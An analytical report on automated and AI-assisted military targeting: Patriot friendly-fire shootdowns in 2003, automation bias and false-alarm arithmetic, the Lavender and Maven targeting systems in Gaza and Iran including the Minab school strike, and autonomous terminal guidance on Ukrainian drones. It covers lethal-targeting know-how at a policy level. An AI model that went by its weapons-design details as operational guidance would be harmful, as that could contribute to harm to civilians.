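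A mostly automatic defence made sense for Safeguard, which was meant for the first minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley's early studies found that Patriot's software was too "brittle" to handle unusual cases reliably in these conditions. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

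The Army later upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. Crews therefore used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on research about people who supervise automation, and he urged Patriot's developers to be cautious but did not persuade them. The laboratory published a version of the paper 13 years later in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

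### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was at about 18,000 feet over Kuwait and had just begun to descend towards its base. A Patriot crew was monitoring the same airspace for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes how the crew shot down the Tornado.

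The radar picked up the Tornado, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both airmen instantly. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

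US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed the rules. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge. The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Some units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

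On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala in central Iraq when Patriot missiles shot one of them down. There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised Central Command's account, in which a Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the crews at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

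Hawley instead writes that radar interference had produced a false track and there was no incoming missile. The officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on Lieutenant Nathan White's jet.

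The two accounts are partly compatible. Ding explains that when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. This could be why two batteries tracking a jet both reported a missile. It doesn't establish whether the command centre meant to fire, which matters to an engineer because better information might have prevented a deliberate launch, whereas an accidental one calls for different controls.

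An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considers the board's finding hindsight bias, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than during the engagement.

### What misled the crews

The classification rules were the first problem. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The British inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, although tighter rules may miss a weapon that intelligence officers have overlooked. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles,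 but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training.

The second problem was identification friend or foe (IFF), the system of electronic challenges and replies. Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of an enemy, but a friendly aircraft can also fail to reply. The Tornado's transponder probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a broken transponder, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The ground crew had checked only the encrypted signal, called Mode 4, before the engines started.

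The battery hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered this a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the codes might not have saved this aircraft. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

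The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if it had seen more of the airspace. The board found that isolation was a general problem, because Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships could not reliably share and match their tracks.

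Better communication links alone would not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries involved did communicate and passed on the same error. A second identification is useful only if it comes from a source that fails in different ways, such as another kind of sensor or an air controller who knows the flight schedule.

### Automation bias

The remaining failure mode was automation bias. Crews tended to accept Patriot's output without checking it enough. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. The team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley recounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that they concluded automation bias had contributed to both shootdowns.

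The team mostly blamed decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could, then left operators to watch for mistakes. Trainers drilled crews in fixed procedures instead of teaching them to question a track. The Army's own board criticised a "blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users. The British inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms.

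This is good evidence that the Army encouraged over-reliance. The evidence about the individual crews is weaker because the team worked backwards from two accidents and had no comparison group. The only check available to the crew that shot down the Tornado was the IFF challenge, and its result was consistent with the software's classification, so they didn't ignore a warning. A careful crew with the same screen, the same lack of an IFF reply and the same minute to decide might also have fired. Bias would be easier to establish if investigators had found crews who dismissed clear evidence that a track was friendly. The Army board thought such evidence existed in the F/A-18 case, at least after launch, but Hawley disagreed.

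### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier can mislead a crew if enemies are rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot units faced nine missiles. If, for illustration, the system flagged 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of friendly sorties, it would flag about nine missiles and 410 friendly sorties.

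| | Flagged as a missile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 8.91 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Friendly sorties | 410 | 40,590 | 41,000 |

Only 8.91 of about 419 alarms, or roughly 2 per cent, would be missiles. An operator who concludes from the system's 99 per cent accuracy that an alarm is 99 per cent certain to be real has overlooked how many friendly aircraft there are. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about one friendly sortie in 41,000.

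A second alarm would help if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. The starting odds of a missile are 9 to 41,000, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 99, so two alarms raise them to about 2.15 to 1, a probability of 68 per cent. If the same interference or classification rules caused both alarms, the second adds almost no evidence. The operators near Karbala grew more confident with each report, which would have been reasonable only if the reports were independent.

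The example simplifies a good deal. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, each of which could misjudge the aircraft repeatedly. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. A descending jet with a silent transponder is far more likely to cause an error than one whose transponder responds. The nine attackers were all ballistic missiles, so that count is wrong for judging the Tornado alarm, which was for an anti-radiation missile. The odds that an alarm is real also change by the minute, and are higher during a known missile attack than on a quiet night.

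The real system was much better than the imaginary one. US batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, although nobody has published how many false alarms the crews declined to fire at. But those two mistakes were 18 per cent of the 11 times the batteries fired.

A low probability that an alarm is a real missile doesn't by itself mean that a crew should hold fire. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers had a fix but hadn't treated it as urgent, because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. In the imaginary example, firing at every alarm would destroy 410 friendly aircraft to stop about nine missiles. That would reduce the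 total harm only if letting a missile through was at least 46 times as bad as losing an aircraft.

### Requirements and repairs

Each failure mode leads to a different requirement. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the last column shows what the armed forces did about the problem.

| Failure mode | Possible requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules too broad | The software flags fewer than 1 in 40,000 recorded friendly flights, and at least 99 in 100 of the missiles that intelligence officers expect | The Army upgraded the software |
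| Failed identification | Every aircraft answers a challenge after take-off, and the cockpit warns of every transponder fault | A senior RAF commander recommended both, and Britain was carrying out the recommendations by May 2004 |
| Isolated battery | A battery without a data link cannot fire automatically | The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions behind each launch |
| Crews trained to trust the system | In simulations, crews hold fire on 19 of 20 mislabelled friendly aircraft and still engage 19 of 20 real missiles | Training now includes similar incidents and teaches crews to question a classification |
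| An order to get ready that fires a missile | Making a launcher ready never starts an engagement | A new setting, Weapon Safe, requires operators to consent to each engagement |

Testing the first requirement would take about 120,000 recorded flights without a false alarm, by the same calculation as for the patrol boat. Live trials can't supply that many, but recordings of wartime air traffic might. The recordings would have to include aircraft with silent transponders, because the software is likely to misidentify those. The fourth requirement has to count failures to fire at real threats as well as shots at friendly aircraft, because otherwise a crew could meet it by never firing.

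Weapon Safe is the clearest improvement. Standby had been an improvised safeguard, and by Hawley's account the officer at the command centre either didn't know or forgot what undoing it would do. Directive 3000.09 now requires controls that show which actions a weapon will take by itself. In a simple test, trained operators could hear a series of orders, including "bring your launchers to ready", and say after each one whether the system would fire.

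After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took the more drastic step of forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributed to luck. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

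By then, the repairs had left other problems unsolved. Training courses weren't much longer than before the war, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. One reason is that the Pentagon usually fixes software requirements at the start and leaves most testing with real crews until the end, when changes cost the most. Hawley and Ding both want operators involved while the design can still change.

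Air defenders have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the incident. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That case may not have involved automated batteries, because unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

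### Why a human in the loop would not have been enough

People took part in both decisions. By the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado looked at the track, checked for a reply and launched the missile themselves. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented this, since the crew approved the launch. Before the F/A-18 was hit, commanders had added a human step, and by Hawley's account that step triggered the launch.

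A person can catch a machine's mistake only with some information the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and practice in disagreeing with the machine. Vane described the difficulty of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's research experience, people are bad at this kind of supervision, and an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. People also get little time to review targets proposed by software, which raises the same concern.

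The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the identification failures left them so little time and information. The Tornado shootdown partly supports both views. The Patriot crew lacked the information to recognise the aircraft as friendly, but they didn't need to if the software would have corrected itself while they waited. A designer could therefore require a track to keep meeting the criteria for a set number of seconds before anyone fires, unless impact is expected sooner. The right delay depends on how fast real missiles fly.

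More human control can also make matters worse if people misread correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads. An engineer with combat experience had fought for a rate-of-climb indicator in the 1970s. The crew may also have followed the wrong aircraft. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier, and the crew then asked for an update on the old number. Unlike Patriot's crews, who needed reasons to doubt their screen, the Vincennes crew needed one that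 made the correct data easy to read.

Hawley still wants a high level of automation for mass missile attacks, when operators can't check every target. Limiting automatic fire to certain conditions would be more useful than requiring consent to every shot. For example, Patriot might fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, and only in a sector that air controllers have closed to friendly aircraft, with safe corridors elsewhere for returning jets, as the Defense Science Board recommended. If Patriot fired at a ghost track in that sector, it would waste a missile but wouldn't kill a friendly pilot.

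## Software that proposes targets: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in the US military

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one radar track. Officers who choose targets for air strikes usually have longer because buildings are fixed targets, but software can now propose far more targets than a staff has time to examine. The Israeli military's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System are both decision-support systems, so a person formally approves each strike. The public evidence about them is uneven, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

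| | Lavender | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Data about people in Gaza, such as their phones and contacts | Drone video, satellite pictures, radar data, text and existing target records |
| What comes out | A score for how likely each person is to belong to an armed group | Detected objects on a map, and proposed targets that staff move through the approval process |
| Who approves | Israeli officers, before an air strike | US commanders and their staff |
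| What officials confirm | The military uses information systems to help analysts, but denies that AI identifies militants | AI helped to find targets in 2024 and in the 2026 war against Iran |
| What only unnamed sources report | The score, the number of people marked, the error rate and the length of reviews | Maven recommended a school as a target, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much |

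### How Lavender marked people

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, engineers trained the software on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for other people in Gaza with similar traits, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) summary, and officers chose the score above which they would treat someone as a militant.

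A lower cutoff gives an air force more targets, but it also includes more people who merely resemble militants. One of the six officers said that the people who trained the software had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas members. If so, the software learned a wrong definition, and those mistakes would have been scored as correct in a test that used the same labels.

In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. The Israeli military reportedly used two other programs with it. Habsora, also called the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

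The officers said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found about 90 per cent correctly marked. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. They didn't have to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted.

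In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It also says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because nobody has published the software, the list or the sample. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. An army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. The article suggests that software like this could be a useful starting point if enough analysts followed up each recommendation, and raises the question of whether they did. The officers and the military contradict each other on that point.

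### 3,700 people and 206 hours

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people. This estimate is rough even if the officers reported the check accurately, because it comes from a sample. For example, if the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly marked, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. If officers lowered the cutoff after the check, the error rate probably rose.

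Lavender's list could contain 3,700 errors even if the software rarely made mistakes, because most of the cases it examined were harmless, as with Patriot. If it scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people, it wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. This total is only an illustration, because the 20 seconds come from one officer's description of their own practice and other reviews may have taken longer. Reviewing each name for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working 60 hours a week could finish in a little over six weeks. The army could probably have done this, though it would have slowed the bombing.

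What the reviewer checks matters as much as how long the review takes. Confirming that a person is male removes women from the list, but it can't show that a man was marked by mistake because he shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to a militant. The officers described both errors. A review that caught 80 per cent of the 3,700 mistakes would still leave 740 people wrongly marked.

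These figures do not measure deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people who were not on it. According to +972 Magazine, officers could at times accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant. The military says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually. If the magazine's account is right, many civilians would have died even with perfect identification, because attacks on correctly identified men also killed their relatives and neighbours.

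### Maven's early record

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video by computer. The Pentagon and its contractors trained vision models on large collections of images and video. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) cites Manson's book to date the models' introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir took its place.

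Palantir's Maven Smart System puts different kinds of data on one screen. Staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which can condense days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system also includes Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions such as snow. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released newer figures, and vision models have improved greatly since, so these are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026. They still illustrate distribution shift well, since a commander who knew only the average would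 have expected twice the accuracy Maven had in snow. A single percentage also doesn't show how often the software overlooked tanks and how often it mistook tractors for tanks, an error that can kill a farmer.

Even a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State group, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men on their way home from an olive press and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but detection couldn't establish whether the people inside were a threat. Shabibi reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

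Officials first linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, according to Airwars.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command used Maven by March 2026. In a memo that month, the Pentagon set out to make Maven a program of record, with stable funding, before the end of September. It promised that this would enable rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability (Bloomberg, 2026). US forces were already using Maven widely against Iran.

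### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. According to Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets, and insisted that people approved the strike.

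Outdated data is the best-supported cause. The school building was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, but a fence had separated the two by 2016. Satellite pictures showed a painted sports field, three public entrances, and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the record the Defense Intelligence Agency sent to Central Command still labelled the building a military target. Staff also missed a note identifying it as a school, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report on flaws in the agency's databases and a delayed move to a newer one.

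The old record went unchallenged because of human error. Intelligence officers should check an out-of-date record against recent imagery. They could also have searched the internet. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, which had pictures of its pupils, and its local business listing. A US official told CNN in July that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

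The role of the software is less certain. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In October, Bloomberg reported a fuller account from people involved in the internal review, who said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these claims and notes that Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

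The March and October accounts can both be right. If a database labels a school as a naval building, a program that proposes it as a target has processed the record correctly, much as the patrol boat obeyed an old order. Better vision models might not have helped. The designers could still have made a mistake if Maven's screen didn't show the label's age or warn users when newer pictures contradicted it. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

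Armed forces made similar mistakes long before they had such software. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites two later American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. These cases support Crootof's view that the institution is to blame, but they don't rule out that Maven made an existing weakness worse by leaving less time to notice it.

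According to Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first draft of the inquiry's report in April, but the command was still holding it months later. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or announced a date, and Bloomberg's sources said officials meant to wait until after the November elections. A United Nations fact-finding mission had meanwhile found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran, as Lotz reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026). The mission's finding on Minab concerns the attack itself and doesn't establish what Maven contributed.

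### What a reviewer can judge

Someone who reviews a proposed target usually can't see how the software chose it. Large learned models are opaque, meaning neither users nor developers can reliably trace how an input led to an output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, agree that a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control, for reasons such as time pressure and automation bias, both of which the Patriot accidents illustrate.

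They still think that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, practical judgment, trained intuition and at least minimal knowledge of how the system behaves. A targeting program might correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a reason to spare him, because no designer can include every such reason in the training data. In one of their examples, a security service's software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The reviewer can check the model's output against the video without knowing what went wrong inside the model.

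The same approach works for much of what Maven detects. An analyst can look at a picture and see that a supposed missile launcher is a lorry. Lavender's output, as the officers describe it, is much harder to judge, because a photograph can't show that someone belongs to an armed group. A reviewer who gets a name and a high score can't judge the score without the calls, contacts or reports behind it. At Minab, too, reviewers needed evidence from outside the software. According to Semafor, staff with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite pictures with older ones.

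Intuition is also only as reliable as the feedback that trained it. An officer who approves a strike from a distant headquarters may never learn that the man killed was a teacher, and after a thousand approvals may be more confident but no more accurate. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource. A reviewer who checks the fifth name of a shift carefully may no longer be careful by the two-hundredth.

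They also want training and guidelines to rest on human qualities that can't be quantified. A programme can still measure how well reviewers perform. Testers could mix false proposals with real ones, count how many of the false ones the reviewers reject, and remove them all before any attack. The 3/n rule from the patrol boat's trials would give an upper limit for the share of false proposals that a team approves. The testers should include outdated records as well as bad detections, because a team can be good at spotting one and bad at spotting the other.

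### Requirements for proposed targets

For this kind of software, "reliable" should mean that a proposed target is correct when the weapon arrives. Measuring reliability requires ground truth, which is knowledge of the facts from a source other than the software. Testers can get it for tanks by parking real ones and decoys on a range, in summer and in snow.

Ground truth about who belongs to an armed group is much harder to get. The staff who checked Lavender's sample may have relied on the same phone records and informants as the software, so they could have repeated its errors. In a better test, analysts would use different sources to assess a mixture of marked and unmarked people, without seeing the scores. Some cases would still be uncertain, and the team should count those separately. Treating every doubtful person as correctly marked would make the software look more accurate than it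 is and reverse the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

For a fixed building, a simpler but useful requirement is that an analyst compare the target record with pictures less than, say, 30 days old before anyone approves the target. Anyone who made this comparison for the Minab target would have had a good chance of noticing the playground.

"Traceable" means that each proposal is stored with the record it was based on, that record's date, the software version and the evidence the reviewer examined. An inspector could choose 100 past targets at random and ask the unit to reconstruct each decision within a day. Eleven days after the Minab strike, investigators still didn't fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had a newer version. If officers really had no duty to look at the underlying intelligence,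 a log for Lavender might have contained little more than an officer's approval.

The "responsible" principle requires a named person to exercise real judgment before an attack. A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but an officer can evade it by letting the timer run out without looking at anything. A better rule would specify what the reviewer must do, such as examining a current picture or two independent sources, looking for signs of civilians, and writing down why the target is lawful.

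Setting a minimum content for each review also limits how many targets a headquarters can properly approve in a day, because its reviewers have limited time. Forty reviewers who each work eight hours and spend half an hour on every target can review 640 a day. Maven can produce 1,000 target packages in an hour, according to doc.surf, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so it could produce a day's work for those reviewers in less than 40 minutes.

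The same article puts the number of targets struck in Iran during the first two weeks at 6,000, an average of 429 a day. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take about 27 people a day working eight-hour shifts. According to The New York Times, the two main intelligence agencies concerned have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands, so a half-hour check looks feasible even in a large campaign.

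The opening day of a war may be far busier than the average day. A missile launcher can drive away within half an hour, so mobile targets need a quicker procedure, perhaps based on live video. But planners can check buildings before the war begins. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its target lists in the weeks before the attack on Iran. It is unclear whether the school was among them. If reviewers couldn't keep up, commanders could have postponed strikes on unchecked buildings.

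The person who approves a strike can't be accountable for everything, especially not for a database that other people neglected for ten years. Others should be accountable for the age of the records and the number of reviewers. In 2022 the Pentagon began to build expertise in preventing civilian harm, through a programme that called for real-time mapping of civilians and deeper analysis of risks before attacks. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. No one can know whether they would have saved the school, but a specialist responsible for locating civilians would have had a reason to check for them there.

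### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides all the armed services in choosing and attacking targets. It did not disclose the new version, which Bloomberg reported on 25 June. The text remained secret, leaving the 2018 edition as the only public one, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article about Bloomberg's report by the software company SoftwareSeni. SoftwareSeni interprets the new doctrine as no longer requiring commanders to approve each engagement in advance. They would instead supervise the targets that AI recommends, watch for civilians and be able to veto an attack, sometimes within seconds.

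If this is accurate, the change resembles a move from Patriot's semi-automatic mode to its automatic one. Reviewers who fall behind delay attacks that require their consent, but if they can only veto, the attacks go ahead and the reviewers' pace no longer limits how many there are. Requirements for such a system would have to specify what happens when nobody responds, and when the target is a building, the safer default is to wait.

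Relying on one company's interpretation of a document that outsiders can't read would be unwise. Doctrine also doesn't override Directive 3000.09. An arrangement that lets attacks go ahead unless someone objects may count as an autonomous weapon under that directive and need senior review.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service has incorporated updates from the revised joint document into its own targeting doctrine. These include 50 revised definitions and recent changes to dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that appear too late for normal planning. The Air Force also added requirements for mitigating and responding to civilian harm, although the administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for this work the year before. Units may therefore have fewer specialists to help them meet the new requirements.

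### Safer strikes or more of them

Supporters of such software argue that it makes attacks more precise and so reduces civilian casualties. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends putting AI tools into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and tell engineers what needs fixing. Good software could help prevent the kind of mistake made at Minab, because a program can compare thousands of target records with current maps where hurried staff would check only a few.

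Critics reply that the tools mainly increase the number of strikes, while human review becomes a formality. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine called themselves a "rubber stamp". Wood and colleagues add that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the preference for acting over doing nothing. An officer with a long list of ready targets has to justify not striking them.

Both sides could be right about the same tool. If it halves the civilian deaths per strike and commanders then order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50 per cent. More strikes also lead to more mistakes from outdated records. If one in every 1,000 target records is dangerously out of date, a force that attacks 100 targets will probably make no such mistakes, but one that attacks 6,000 should expect about six.

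Direct evidence of how these systems affect civilian harm is scarce. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction in 2017, and reported that harm increased. But the number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so the rise could also reflect a more intense campaign or looser rules. Researchers would need to know how many strikes each force carried out, how many civilians died in each strike, and which targets the software had proposed. If Maven keeps the records that traceability requires, the Pentagon already knows which targets it proposed and could release that information without publishing the algorithms.

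## Attack drones in Ukraine that finish the flight without a radio link

Drone pilots in Ukraine usually watch their target on live video, but jamming often cuts their radio link in the last part of the flight. Both armies therefore use drones with software that can finish an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot has more recent information than officers who approve targets in Maven, who may never see the target and may rely on a record that is years old. But the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

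### Why the link fails near the target

Most of these drones are small quadcopters that carry explosives and crash into the target. The pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, explains why the radio link is weakest near the target, where the pilot needs it most. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

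One way around jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. The pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The alternative is software that takes over the steering before the drone reaches the jammer, so the attack can continue if the link is lost.

### What the pilot decides and what the software does

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack on Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. Surveillance drone footage had shown signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses, and jamming had stopped two ordinary attack drones. A pilot and a navigator then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed they had found the right building. The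 pilot flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost the link on the way down and exploded against an outer wall.

The crew decided whether to attack, what to attack and when. The software tracked the building in the camera image and corrected the drone's heading and speed. It didn't assess whether the building was a lawful target, and it would have guided the drone into a school in the same way. According to CSIS's 2026 paper on defining autonomy, a typical strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

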